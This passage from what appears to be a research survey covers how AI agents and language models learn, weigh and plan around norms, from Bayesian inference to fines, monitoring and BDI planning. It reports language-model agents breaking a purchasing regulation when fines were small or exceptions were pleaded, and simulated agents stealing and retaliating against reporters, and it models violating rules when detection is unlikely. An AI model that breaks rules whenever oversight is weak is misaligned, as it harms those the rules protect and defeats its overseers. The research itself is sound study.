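A norm that everyone obeys looks like a habit, because there are no violations to punish. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner made the opposite mistake of taking a regularity for a norm. It never saw agents move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, only because regular cleaning kept the river below that level, but it concluded that they must not move then. The same problem arises with people. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, observe that someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same from outside whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

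Like Anagnou and Salge, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses sanctions to distinguish norms from other patterns of behaviour. An agent that observes only compliant behaviour therefore cannot tell the two apart, because it does not see how others would react to a deviation.

Suppose the newcomer in the apple example considers a third hypothesis, that there is no ban but agents avoid the apples for some other reason, such as difficult ground. The newcomer initially gives the ban and the difficult ground a probability of 10 per cent each, and agents leave the apples alone 90 per cent of the time under either. Four avoidances now raise the probability of a ban to only 48 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without the third hypothesis. Further avoidances can never raise it above 50 per cent, because avoidance is equally likely under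 both explanations. But if the newcomer then sees one agent take an apple and get punished for it, the probability of a ban rises to 98 per cent.

The newcomer can wait for such a violation, ask the others, or break the suspected rule and see what happens. Waiting may take a long time if violations are rare, and breaking the rule is risky if the suspicion is correct.

### Language models and familiar norms

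Language models learn a lot about human norms from text before they interact with any particular community. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various behaviours are in various settings, such as laughing at a job interview, and asked models to predict the average rating for each of 555 such combinations. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any participant, and three later models came closer than 96 to 99 per cent of participants. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they were asked to predict the average, whereas the participants gave their own ratings.

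The models made similar systematic errors. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while the participants' average was 6.4. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while the participants' average was 7.7.

Language models also recognise norms in described events fairly easily. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room. The models had to identify the norm, any violation of it, and any praise or scolding. They answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly for the stories and 84 per cent for the comic strips. They had the most trouble with stories in which a character scolds bystanders for failing to scold the offender, where median accuracy was 75 per cent.

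Models are less reliable at predicting how people enforce norms. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that they expect more punishment and more intervention after a violation than people do. This bias could distort the inference described above. An agent that expects people to punish nearly every violation will treat a lack of punishment as strong evidence that no norm exists, and may overlook norms that people enforce leniently.

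Acting on a norm that nobody has mentioned is much harder than answering questions about one. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models control a simulated household agent in 550 scenes. In each scene, the agent could reach an ordinary goal with or without violating a norm. For example, it could cross a road at the crosswalk or away from it. The instructions did not mention the norm, although the relevant facts were visible. The models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. They never washed a used dish or returned a shared object unless something prompted them to. A hint about the general category, such as "traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8 per cent.

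Zhao and colleagues then tested which kind of information Gemini 3 Pro lacked. Giving it general norms retrieved from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. Giving it a written description of the relevant objects and people, which did not mention any norm, raised compliance to 67.1 per cent. The model apparently had the abstract norm already but failed to detect that it applied to the scene.

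### Language models and unfamiliar norms

Tests with familiar norms don't show whether a model can learn a new one. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms, which set things like the door agents must leave by, the direction they must walk round a room or the shape of a queue. A newcomer controlled by a language model spends 200 steps with other agents in a simulated café, shop or similar place. A red cross appears on any agent that violates the norm, and at least one of the other agents violates it in every episode. The newcomer keeps a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. It then attempts new tasks using only its final statement, and succeeds at a task if it completes it without violating the norm.

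Claude Opus 5 was the best of the seven language models, with a success rate of 55.3 per cent in the layout where it had learned the norm and 51.3 per cent in new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 44.0 per cent in the familiar layout, but 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm. The model could usually follow a norm that it knew, so its main difficulty was finding out the norm.

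The written statements improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then very little, although violations continued to supply evidence. The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from compliant behaviour. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but kept the belief until it received a penalty itself. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the belief after seeing a few of those moves. Training a small model on some of the norms raised its score on others of the same type from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching.

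In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell a norm from a mere regularity. A newcomer joins a group that discusses exam questions, and the others share their reasoning only with agents whose messages follow a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Other agents get the reply "No response." Newcomers that had only a memory of past rounds largely failed to learn the rule. They did better when a second language model studied the past conversations and edited their messages to fit.

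The researchers then gave members of the group personal quirks that nobody enforced. The editing models copied these along with the norm, and the models that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the model wrote down a rule requiring that symbol, another symbol and two extra words. Comparing accepted messages with rejected ones reduced the copying but did not stop it. Wynn and colleagues also limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them used up space. The models still copied the quirks, ran out of space, and followed the actual norm less often. Children also copy pointless actions, but less when copying has a drawback.

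Li and colleagues obtained a more favourable result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an additional habit that nobody punished. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. However, *NormGym* marks each violation publicly as it happens, while a newcomer in the discussion group learns only that something in a message was wrong. Li and colleagues also used only norms the model had already shown it could learn. Current models can probably tell a norm from a habit when sanctions are clear and immediate, but the evidence that they can do so from vaguer signals is weak.

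### Conformity without a representation of the norm

An agent can also learn to conform from penalties alone, without forming a statement of the norm. Li and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQNs) this way for comparison. A DQN is a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. At each step, the agent received the task reward, minus a penalty if it had violated the norm. They trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps.

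After a million training steps with penalties, the two versions of the network completed 8.0 and 12.7 per cent of the tasks without a violation in the layout where they had trained, and 2.0 per cent in new layouts. Nearly all their successes involved norms about which places an agent may enter. A network can conform to such a norm by assigning a low value to certain squares, but those values don't help in a building where the forbidden area is somewhere else. Because these agents conformed badly even in the layout where they had trained, the results do not show how well a more successful learner would transfer to new ones.

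Learning of this kind may be enough when both the norm and the setting stay the same. The trained agent doesn't have to deliberate, so it can act quickly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, whose own agents reason with explicit rules, suggest that some practices and rituals are best represented as habits, and that learning a compliant habit is often more efficient than planning compliance each time.

An agent that learns norms from penalties adapts poorly when a norm changes. Suppose fines have taught a physician agent never to give vaccine doses to relatives of staff, and the centre then announces an exception for doses that are about to expire. The agent has only a low estimate of the reward for giving these doses, which the announcement does not change. As long as it avoids the action, it never discovers that the fine has gone. If it still tries actions at random from time to time, the estimate will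 gradually recover. When a new ban is introduced, the agent has to violate it and be penalised, probably many times, before its behaviour changes. Alcaraz describes techniques for adjusting to shifting norms without restarting learning, which would make the change easier.

The agent also can't tell a fine from any other loss, since its estimates combine them all into one number. It therefore can't explain the rule to a newcomer or recognise that another agent has broken it. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents can recognise violations, because their classifiers judge the conduct of others, but these agents can't put the rule into words either. Karli's assistant has a separate record of each norm, so one new sentence is enough to change what it does.

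## Weighing goals against penalties

An agent that knows a norm applies to it has to decide whether to comply. A common rule for this decision comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else, but different benefits and costs.

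An agent that simply maximises its average payoff violates a norm when

g > p × f

Here g is the gain from the violation, f is the penalty, and p is the probability that it is imposed. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, the expected penalty equals the gain at p = 10/40 = 0.25. The agent therefore violates the norm at p = 0.2, where the expected penalty is 8, and complies at p = 0.3, where it is 12. This assumes that offenders keep their gain even when they are penalized. If the enforcer also takes back the gain, the agent gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 40 with probability p, so the threshold falls to 10/50 = 0.2.

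Suppose the physician agent in the vaccination centre values using the last dose at 10, the penalty for giving it to a colleague's relative is 40, and the freezer does not block the request. If the centre audits one record in five, the expected penalty is 8 and the agent gives the dose, but auditing one in three raises the expected penalty to about 13, so the agent lets the dose expire.

The result also depends on the alternatives. If there is an even chance that an eligible patient will arrive in time, waiting is worth 5, so the violation gains only 5 more than waiting and the threshold falls to 0.125. Auditing one record in five is then enough to deter the agent. Complying may also take time, for example to phone eligible patients, and *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* (2026) has the agent account for the extra actions that compliance requires.

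Different combinations of p and f give the same expected penalty. A fine of 40 with a probability of 0.25 and a fine of 100 with a probability of 0.1 both cost an offender 10 on average. Detection is expensive. In 1965, American police and courts spent about $500 per reported major felony. An enforcer could therefore save money by checking rarely and punishing heavily. However, Becker notes that people with judicial experience generally think offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. In Becker's model, this would mean offenders like taking risks. An agent programmed with the formula above responds equally to both, because it uses only their product.

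### Sequences of decisions

A violation can also affect what an agent can do later. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) therefore builds penalties into a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent, a reward R(s) for each state s, and the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from s to s′. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In 2012, Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues presented the normative MDP, which adds explicit norms, to help an agent estimate what an electronic contract is worth before signing it.

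Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (2014), define a norm by four items: whether it is an obligation or a prohibition, the states in which it applies, the states that it requires or forbids, and a sanction. The sanction has two parts. One is a penalty ρ(s), and the other is a forced move to a state φ(s). If D(s) is the probability that the enforcer detects a violation in state s, a single norm changes the reward and the transitions in a violating state as follows:

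R′(s) = R(s) − D(s) ρ(s)

T′(s, a, s′) = (1 − D(s)) T(s, a, s′) + D(s) [s′ = φ(s)]

The square bracket equals 1 if s′ is the state to which the sanction moves the agent, and 0 otherwise. The first line is again the expected penalty. The second line means that an agent may end up in a state it did not choose.

A sanction that restricts what an agent can do afterwards can matter more than a fine. Suppose the physician agent earns 5 points a day from ordinary work and could earn another 10 each day by breaking a rule. The centre detects a violation with probability 0.2 and imposes a fine of 40, so the expected fine is 8 points a day. The agent values a point tomorrow at 0.9 of a point today. Complying is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 points in total. Violating the rule every day brings in an average of 5 + 10 − 8 = 7 points a day, or 70 in total, so the agent violates it. Now suppose the centre keeps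 the same fine and probability of detection but also permanently withdraws the agent's authorisation after the first detected violation. An agent that violates the rule every day then has only an 80 per cent chance of being able to work the next day, and the total falls to 7/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 25. This is less than the 50 points from complying, so the agent complies.

*Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) compares a self-interested agent with one that always complies, under varying penalties and chances of detection, to measure how much an agent gives up by following the norms. In the paper's example, an agent loses 20 points by complying when the only sanction is the fine, and none when it can also lose its authorisation.

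### Monitoring

The probability of a penalty depends on who monitors the agents and how well. Yan and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: a single authority enforces the norms, some agents police the others, or agents enforce the norms on themselves. They also divide enforcement into tasks. A detector notices actions that the norms regulate, an evaluator judges them and selects a sanction, and an executor applies it. A controller then checks whether the sanction worked, and a legislator uses these results to update the norms and sanctions.

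An offender escapes if any of the first three tasks fails. If the detector notices half of all violations, the evaluator recognises 80 per cent of those, and the executor punishes 90 per cent of the recognised ones, the probability of punishment, p, is only 0.36. Human enforcement is often less certain. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites figures from New South Wales, where legal action begins within 90 days for about 30 per cent of non-domestic assaults and 21 per cent of thefts from a person. If p were 0.21, it would take a penalty of about 48 to offset a gain of 10.

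Monitors can also accuse the innocent. If a compliant agent pays the penalty with probability q, complying no longer avoids the whole expected penalty, and the agent violates the norm when

g > (p − q) × f

Suppose an agent gains 10 by violating a norm, the penalty is 40, and the monitor punishes 40 per cent of violators but also 20 per cent of compliant agents. Violating the norm then raises the expected penalty by only 8, so the agent violates it. If the monitor never punished compliant agents, the increase would be 16 and the agent would comply. A monitor that becomes stricter by accusing both violators and compliant agents more often may therefore fail to deter violations.

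Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi studied the cost of monitoring in a simulation with lanes made of cells. The agents could see their own position but not the others', and each of eight norms set the direction of travel for one lane. If the system detected an offender, the agent had to pay a fine and turn round. The agents knew the probability of detection, which the researchers varied from 1 to 13 per cent in runs of a million steps. Monitoring cost more as this probability rose, and each sanction also had a fixed cost.

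With ten agents in the lanes, the fines covered the cost of enforcement as long as the probability of detecting a violation was about 9 per cent or less. The enforcer's profit was highest at 3 per cent. Fagundes and colleagues warn that so little detection may leave the agents with serious coordination problems. An enforcer that depends on fines for its income therefore has a reason to tolerate violations, and its profits are a poor measure of how well the norms work.

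### Hints, warnings and quarantine

Sanctions can be milder than a fine or an expulsion. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) used a simulated pandemic to test whether milder reactions also help. A hundred agents, 30 of them infected at the start, move between their homes, a park, a café and a clinic. A norm bans agents with visible symptoms from public places, including the clinic. Healthy agents who meet an offender can force it into quarantine, tell it that it risks quarantine, or hint at their disapproval by acting coldly. Observers mistake a healthy agent for an ill one a fifth of the time.

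The agents learn from rewards which actions to choose. An agent loses one point when it is quarantined. A direct warning counts half as much as a quarantine, and a hint counts 30 per cent as much, as if the agent had learned that it faced a 50 or 30 per cent risk of quarantine. Warnings and hints thus let an agent revise its expected penalty without first being quarantined.

Tzeng and colleagues compared five societies over 20 runs. In one, agents did not react to each other at all. The other four had the same overall frequency of reactions, 38 per cent. In the "penalty" society these were all quarantines. In the remaining three, 20 per cent were quarantines and 18 per cent were warnings, expressed emotions or hints. The society with hints, called Nest, did best on every measure:

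| Society | Infected agents at home | Agents vaccinated | Agents who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reactions | 61% | 82% | 41% |
| Quarantine only | 96% | 37% | 20% |
| Quarantine and warnings | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Quarantine and emotions | 95% | 33% | 29% |
| Quarantine and hints (Nest) | 99% | 94% | 2% |

Hints raised compliance with the norm only slightly, from 96 to 99 per cent. The large difference in deaths accompanied a large difference in vaccination, which the norm did not require. The experiment does not establish why hints had this effect, nor does it separate the effect of hints from that of guilt. Agents in Nest lost half a point through guilt when they violated the norm, while those in the society with warnings did not. The society with emotions included guilt but gave agents no information about future penalties, and it did much worse. The benefit may therefore come from combining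 guilt with such information, and warnings might work as well as hints if the agents also felt guilt. All the agents also communicated honestly and understood each other, which makes hints more informative than they might be elsewhere.

### Adjusting fines while the system runs

Designers rarely know in advance how large a fine should be. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) describes a program that searches for suitable fines by changing them and observing the results. The paper's example is a simulated ring road with two lanes and two norms, a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The city's objectives are short journeys and few stationary cars.

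Each agent has a budget for each norm, which is the largest fine it will pay to violate that norm. Monitoring is perfect, so an agent prefers to comply once the fine exceeds its budget. The experiments used four types of agent, two of which will pay nothing. With equal numbers of each type, a fine of 1 leaves half the agents with a reason to speed, a fine of 2 leaves a quarter, and a fine of 3 leaves none.

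A norm can be useless or harmful if everyone obeys it, so the highest fine is not always the best. The program therefore trains a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other, on records of traffic conditions, compliance and results. If the city's objectives are more likely to be met when agents obey a norm than when they violate it, the program tries to reduce violations, normally by raising the fine. If the opposite is true, it tries to increase them. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested six strategies for choosing the new fines. The most robust one also estimates how much violations of each norm have to change, considering all the norms together.

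Twelve experiments used different populations and norms. Each norm could carry a fine from 0 to 3 in each of two traffic situations, which gave 256 configurations. Between 3 and 96 of these met the target, depending on the experiment. The most robust strategy needed an average of 1 to 12 revisions to find one. In the hardest experiment, where only three configurations met the target, it averaged 12 revisions, while the other strategies averaged 21 to 52.

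In that experiment, 98.8 per cent of the configurations miss the target. The paper gives this figure as the share that a random search would have had to explore, but a random search that never repeats a configuration would try about 63 bad ones on average before finding a good one, which is a quarter of the total. In the hardest case, the most robust strategy is therefore about five times as fast as random search, while the weakest is only slightly faster than random search.

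The program also needs an accurate estimate of the agents' budgets and assumes that these do not change. It revises only the size of the fines, not the content of the norms.

### When a fine becomes a price

The formula g > p × f does not represent the norm itself. An agent facing an expected fine of 8 behaves exactly like one facing a fee of 8, and it stops complying when nobody is watching. One can therefore object that the agent is only buying permission to do what it wants, not following a norm. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) cites Gneezy and Rustichini's well-known study of daycare centres that introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they saw the fine as a price for the extra time.

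An economist might reply that the enforcer sometimes wants a penalty to work as a price. Becker asks how many offences society should permit, given what it costs to prevent them. If the expected fine equals the harm done, agents will violate the norm only when they gain more than others lose. This is a reasonable way to treat a driver who speeds to get a woman in labour to hospital. But the enforcer has to measure the harm in the same units as the gain, which is difficult when the harm is, say, a loss of public trust in how a centre allocates vaccines.

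Another reply is that a fine differs from a price because a repeat offender may face a larger fine or exclusion, while a customer can buy again on the same terms. The difference then depends on the enforcer as well as the agent. On the ring road, a car that has paid a speeding fine cannot incur another until it completes a lap, so the fine works much like a price for one lap of speeding. In the physician example, the sanction was loss of authorisation, which the agent could not treat as a routine expense.

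The designer can also give compliance a value of its own, n, so that the agent violates the norm only when

g > p × f + n

The guilt in Nest is a term of this kind. Theories of why people obey the law suggest where such a term might come from. Okamoto and colleagues summarise Tyler's view that people obey mainly because they regard the authority as legitimate, and Sunstein and McAdams's view that laws signal what is socially appropriate. They also cite Bénabou and Tirole's argument that a weak financial incentive can displace the moral one. A small fine can therefore be worse than none. Suppose the gain is 10 and n is 12, so the agent complies without a fine. If a fine with an expected cost of 3 reduces n to 6, the total is only 9 and the agent violates the norm. With n still at 6, an expected cost of 5 would bring the total to 11 and restore compliance.

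These replies show how an agent can weigh penalties without reducing every norm to its penalty. For Kampik and colleagues, a norm-aware agent only has to recognise the norm and choose whether to comply, whatever its motive. *Programming norm-aware agents* likewise describes an agent that violates a norm and accepts the sanction if this is in its overall interests. The objection therefore applies more to systems that rely on penalties alone than to the definition of norm-awareness.

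### Language models and penalties

Nobody programs the formula into a language model, so researchers have to test whether its compliance follows the incentives. Okamoto and colleagues had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The instructions mentioned a state regulation on certified suppliers, and the researchers varied the regulation's wording and the penalty.

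Complying cost at least $2,400. An agent that only minimised expected costs would violate the rule if it believed there was no fine. It would also violate the rule under the small fine, which was $2,400 with an audit described as unlikely. Under the large fine, which was $7,200 with a likely audit, it would comply if it put the probability of being fined above a third.

Most models behaved quite differently. When the rule was a plain command and the instructions mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 complied every time, and the other two did so in 96 and 83 per cent of cases. Adding the small fine left five models at 100 per cent but reduced compliance in the other seven, and the average fell from 98 to 84 per cent. Four of the models illustrate the range:

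| Model | Command, no fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Command, small fine | Explicitly optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 72% | 84% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 60% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 40% | 34% | 18% |

Qwen complied whatever the wording or the fine. Grok's compliance depended more on whether the rule was a command. Gemini complied most when there was no fine and least when the fine was large, which is nearly the opposite of what deterrence predicts. However, the large fine in this comparison came with a statement that using certified suppliers was not mandatory, so the table does not separate the effect of a larger fine from the effect of that statement.

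Okamoto and colleagues interpret the effect of the small fine as the one Gneezy and Rustichini found, but there are at least two other explanations. A model that reads about a legal requirement may assume that the penalty for breaking it is serious. Learning that the fine is small and audits are rare would then lower its expected penalty, and the effect would be ordinary deterrence. Alternatively, the mention of weak enforcement may suggest that the authorities do not take the rule seriously. The condition changes both the fine and the likelihood of an audit, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

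The models usually detected that they were breaking a rule, as their stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of the more than 6,000 violations across the whole study. By contrast, the household agents of Zhao and colleagues mostly failed to detect that a norm applied, although their instructions did not mention it. Compliance fell sharply when a manager authorised an exception or an employee pleaded a deadline, but employees could also persuade a non-compliant model to comply. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent between models, and neither standard benchmarks nor the developers' descriptions of training predicted a model's compliance rate. Ten of the 12 models had openly available weights, so the strongest closed models may behave differently.

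Unlike the purchasing assistants, which only read about penalties, the agents in a study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues received them. These agents all ran on a Grok model and lived in a simulated town, where they could steal, assault each other and set fire to buildings, and victims could report these crimes. In one study, signed records of every action proved 92 per cent of reports, compared with 42 per cent when the only evidence came from witnesses. Crime was lower with the records in four of five paired runs. This fits the idea that certain punishment deters crime, though five pairs are weak evidence.

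Punishment did not reform the offenders. They committed their next crime a median of one simulated hour after a sanction, and they went on to target the agents who had reported them. But a single agent committed between 86 and 100 per cent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and its prompt had instigated this behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent without such a prompt would respond to the same penalties.

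## Fitting norms into an agent's plans

An agent that has decided a norm is worth obeying still has other goals, and some of its plans may already be under way. Complying takes time and can interfere with both. In the BDI design, programmers can make an obligation another goal and use a prohibition to rule out some of the plans.

### One round of deliberation

The agent language N-2APL, which Alechina, Dastani and Logan present in *Programming norm-aware agents*, uses both. Suppose it is 4 pm in the vaccination centre. The physician agent is about to compile tomorrow's patient list, which takes 40 minutes and is due at 5 pm. Then a patient reacts badly to a dose, and the software that manages the centre's norms sends the agent a message:

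obligation(physician, reaction reported, 4:30 pm, suspension)

The message specifies the agent, the state it must bring about, the deadline, and the sanction for missing it. The agent adds "reaction reported by 4:30" to its goals. This goal is as important as avoiding suspension, because the agent cares about the sanction and not about the report. N-2APL has no separate way to represent the probability of a sanction, so the agent reasons as if missing the deadline were certain to lead to suspension.

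Next, the agent needs a plan. Its programmer has written rules of the form

goal ← belief | plan : duration

One rule might specify that if the agent can open the patient's record, it can write and send a report in 25 minutes. If no rule matches the goal, the agent cannot comply, even if avoiding the sanction is a high priority.

The agent then checks whether the new plan fits with the others. Programmers mark the plans that need the agent's full attention, and the agent carries these out one at a time, while other plans can run in parallel. If the report and the list both need full attention, the agent can't work on them at the same time. The scheduling algorithm goes through the plans from most to least important and keeps a plan only if that plan and all those already kept can still meet their deadlines.

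If avoiding suspension matters more than the list, the agent does the report first and finishes at 4:25. The list would then take until 5:05, so the agent drops it, because in this model a goal has no value after its deadline. If the list took only 30 minutes, the agent could do both. If the list mattered more than avoiding suspension, the agent would compile the list, leave the reaction unreported and accept the sanction.

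The agent stores a prohibition without making it a goal, and compares it with the effects of each plan. Suppose sending the report takes the patient's record outside the centre, which another norm forbids. If the sanction for this is worse than suspension, the agent drops the plan. Otherwise it sends the report and accepts the sanction.

The same program can produce very different agents when only its ranking of obligations and goals changes. A "social" agent ranks every obligation above its own goals, while a "selfish" one does the reverse.

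The scheduling algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of plans. It is this fast partly because it ranks goals without adding up their importance, so one important goal outweighs any number of lesser ones. Finding the set of plans with the highest total importance is NP-complete, since it includes the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

The faster method can miss the best schedule. Suppose the agent has three equally important obligations and has time for either one long task or two short ones. It may choose the long task and violate two norms when it could have violated only one. Alechina, Dastani and Logan accept this because the agent never drops a plan to make room for less important ones.

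Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues connected N-2APL to 2OPL, a language for programming the organisation that issues the norms and sanctions. To their knowledge, this was the first working system in which agents deliberate about whether to conform to an organisation's norms. Dybalova then tested the approach on mixed teams of people and agents in a computer game and concluded that norms can coordinate such teams (*Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, 2017).

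*Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents*, by Lee, Padget and colleagues, presents N-Jason, which adds similar abilities to Jason, an existing platform for BDI agents. N-Jason also handles deadlines and priorities, but it focuses on norms that the programmer did not know about. The agent recognises such a norm at run time, and the norm then triggers a plan if the agent has a suitable one.

### Restricting a plan without discarding it

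Some earlier BDI systems enforced a ban by removing whole plans from the agent's library. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI*, object that this limits the agent more than the norm requires. A plan usually has blanks, such as a destination, and a norm may concern only some of the ways to fill them in. Their architecture, ν-BDI, therefore restricts how the agent can fill in the blanks and keeps the plan in the library.

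One example is a plan for emergencies such as floods. The agent isolates area X, evacuates its residents to area Y, and reroutes traffic through area Z. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another obliges the agent to reroute traffic through a nearby area, defined as one numbered between X + 1 and X + 3.

Suppose there are six areas, area 2 needs evacuating, and areas 3 and 6 are also unsafe. Without the norms, the agent has five choices for Y and five for Z, so there are 25 versions of the plan. The ban leaves areas 1, 4 and 5 for the residents, and the obligation leaves areas 3, 4 and 5 for the traffic. The agent can therefore choose among nine versions that comply with both norms.

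If no compliant version would achieve the goal, the agent can add selected norm violations step by step until it finds a version that works. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), extend the architecture so that the agent also ranks the versions and may violate a norm if doing so has a higher utility. They describe processing norms as taking very little computation compared with the rest of the agent's reasoning. However, they assume that actions always succeed, so the agent cannot take into account, for example, that an evacuation bus might break down in an unsafe area.

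N-2APL mainly determines which plans fit into the available time, while ν-BDI determines which version of a plan to use.

### Plans, goals and norms as arguments

People who work with an agent may want to know why it chose a plan that violates a norm. Shams and colleagues therefore have the agent choose its plan by formal argument. Their example is a program that advises people responding to an earthquake.

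In their model, a plan is a timed sequence of actions that satisfies at least one goal. The agent builds a separate graph of arguments for each possible plan. The graph contains an argument for carrying out the plan, an argument for satisfying each achievable goal, and an argument for complying with each norm that the plan activates. These arguments attack each other under the following conditions:

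- A goal attacks the plan if the plan does not satisfy it.
- A norm attacks the plan if the plan violates it.
- Two goals, two norms, or a goal and a norm attack each other if they conflict.

An attack fails if the agent strictly prefers the target to the attacker. The agent then labels the arguments. An argument is "in" if every argument that successfully attacks it is "out", and "out" if at least one of those attackers is "in". The same graph may have several valid labellings. The agent rules out a labelling if another valid one has all the same arguments "in" and at least one more. A plan is justified if it is "in" in at least one of the remaining labellings.

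A small example can use one goal and one norm from the earthquake scenario. The goal is to have a survivors' camp at time 15, with the area secured and a shelter built. The norm forbids the agent to start building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock. Building takes two units. Suppose the agent detects a shock at time 12, so it must not start building at 12, 13 or 14. It has two plans:

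- Plan A starts building at 13 and finishes at 15. It satisfies the goal but violates the norm.
- Plan B starts building at 10 and finishes at 12. It satisfies the goal and complies with the norm.

A shelter started during the ban would be finished at 14, 15 or 16, and the goal requires one at 15. The model therefore counts the goal and the norm as conflicting, and they attack each other in both graphs. In plan A's graph, the norm also attacks the plan. Whether plan A is justified depends on what the agent prefers:

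| The agent prefers | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| The norm | Not justified | Justified |
| The goal | Justified | Justified |
| Neither | Justified | Justified |

If the agent prefers the norm, the goal's attack on it fails, so the norm is "in" and plan A is "out". If the agent prefers the goal, the goal defeats the norm, and nothing else attacks plan A. If it has no preference, there are two labellings. The norm is "in" in one, and the goal and plan A are "in" in the other. Being "in" in one labelling is enough to justify plan A. Nothing attacks plan B in any of these cases.

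The agent chooses among the justified plans by comparing how many goals each satisfies, how many norms it violates, and how much the agent cares about those goals and norms. Plan B is best here because it achieves the same goal as plan A without violating a norm. If the agent could not secure the area in time for plan B, only plan A would remain. An agent that preferred the norm to the goal would then have no justified plan, and the camp would not be ready.

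The result also depends on timing. If the agent had detected the shock at time 5, a shelter started during the ban would be finished by time 9, long before the goal requires one. The model then contains no conflict, so the goal does not attack the norm. A plan to start building at time 6 would not be justified, even for an agent that preferred the goal.

This test for conflict compares the times of one goal and one norm, and does not check whether another plan would satisfy both. So plan A can be justified even though plan B makes the violation unnecessary, and only the final comparison rules plan A out.

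The attacks can also serve as an explanation. In *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2016) use a dialogue game to explain why a plan is justified. Their related version without arguments weighs the utility of the goals a plan achieves against the utility lost through violations. This makes any two plans comparable, but someone has to assign a number to every goal and violation. The argument-based version needs only a ranking, which may be incomplete.

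### Norms that conflict with each other

Two norms that look contradictory can conflict in only some plans. In the earthquake scenario, finishing a shelter triggers a ban, lasting three time units, on stopping the water supply, while detecting contamination triggers an obligation to stop the supply within two time units.

Suppose the agent finishes a shelter at time 10, so it must not stop the water at 10, 11 or 12. If it detects contamination at 11, it has to stop the water at 11 or 12, so it cannot comply with both norms. If it detects contamination at 12, it can wait until 13 and comply with both. Shams and colleagues therefore count such norms as conflicting only if the ban covers the entire period in which the agent could fulfil the obligation. An agent that foresees the conflict may be able to avoid it by building the shelter earlier or later.

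Two obligations also conflict if the agent cannot carry out the two required actions at the same time and one of them takes up the whole period allowed for the other.

When a conflict is unavoidable, the agent has to violate one of the norms. Some earlier planners did not allow violations, so they produced no plan when they could not resolve a conflict. N-2APL uses the priorities of the sanctions to decide which norm to violate, as in the example of the patient's record. In the argument-based model, the two norms attack each other and the agent's preferences determine which attack succeeds. If it has no preference, either choice can be justified. Shams and colleagues chose this rule because a more cautious one would reject both options and give the agent no guidance.

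### Norms that change while a plan is under way

A norm may come into force after the agent has started to act. Suppose a bus is taking residents to area 4 when area 4 floods. In ν-BDI, every norm has a condition that activates it and another that ends it. The agent checks these conditions whenever it updates its beliefs, so it learns at once that evacuating people to area 4 is now forbidden.

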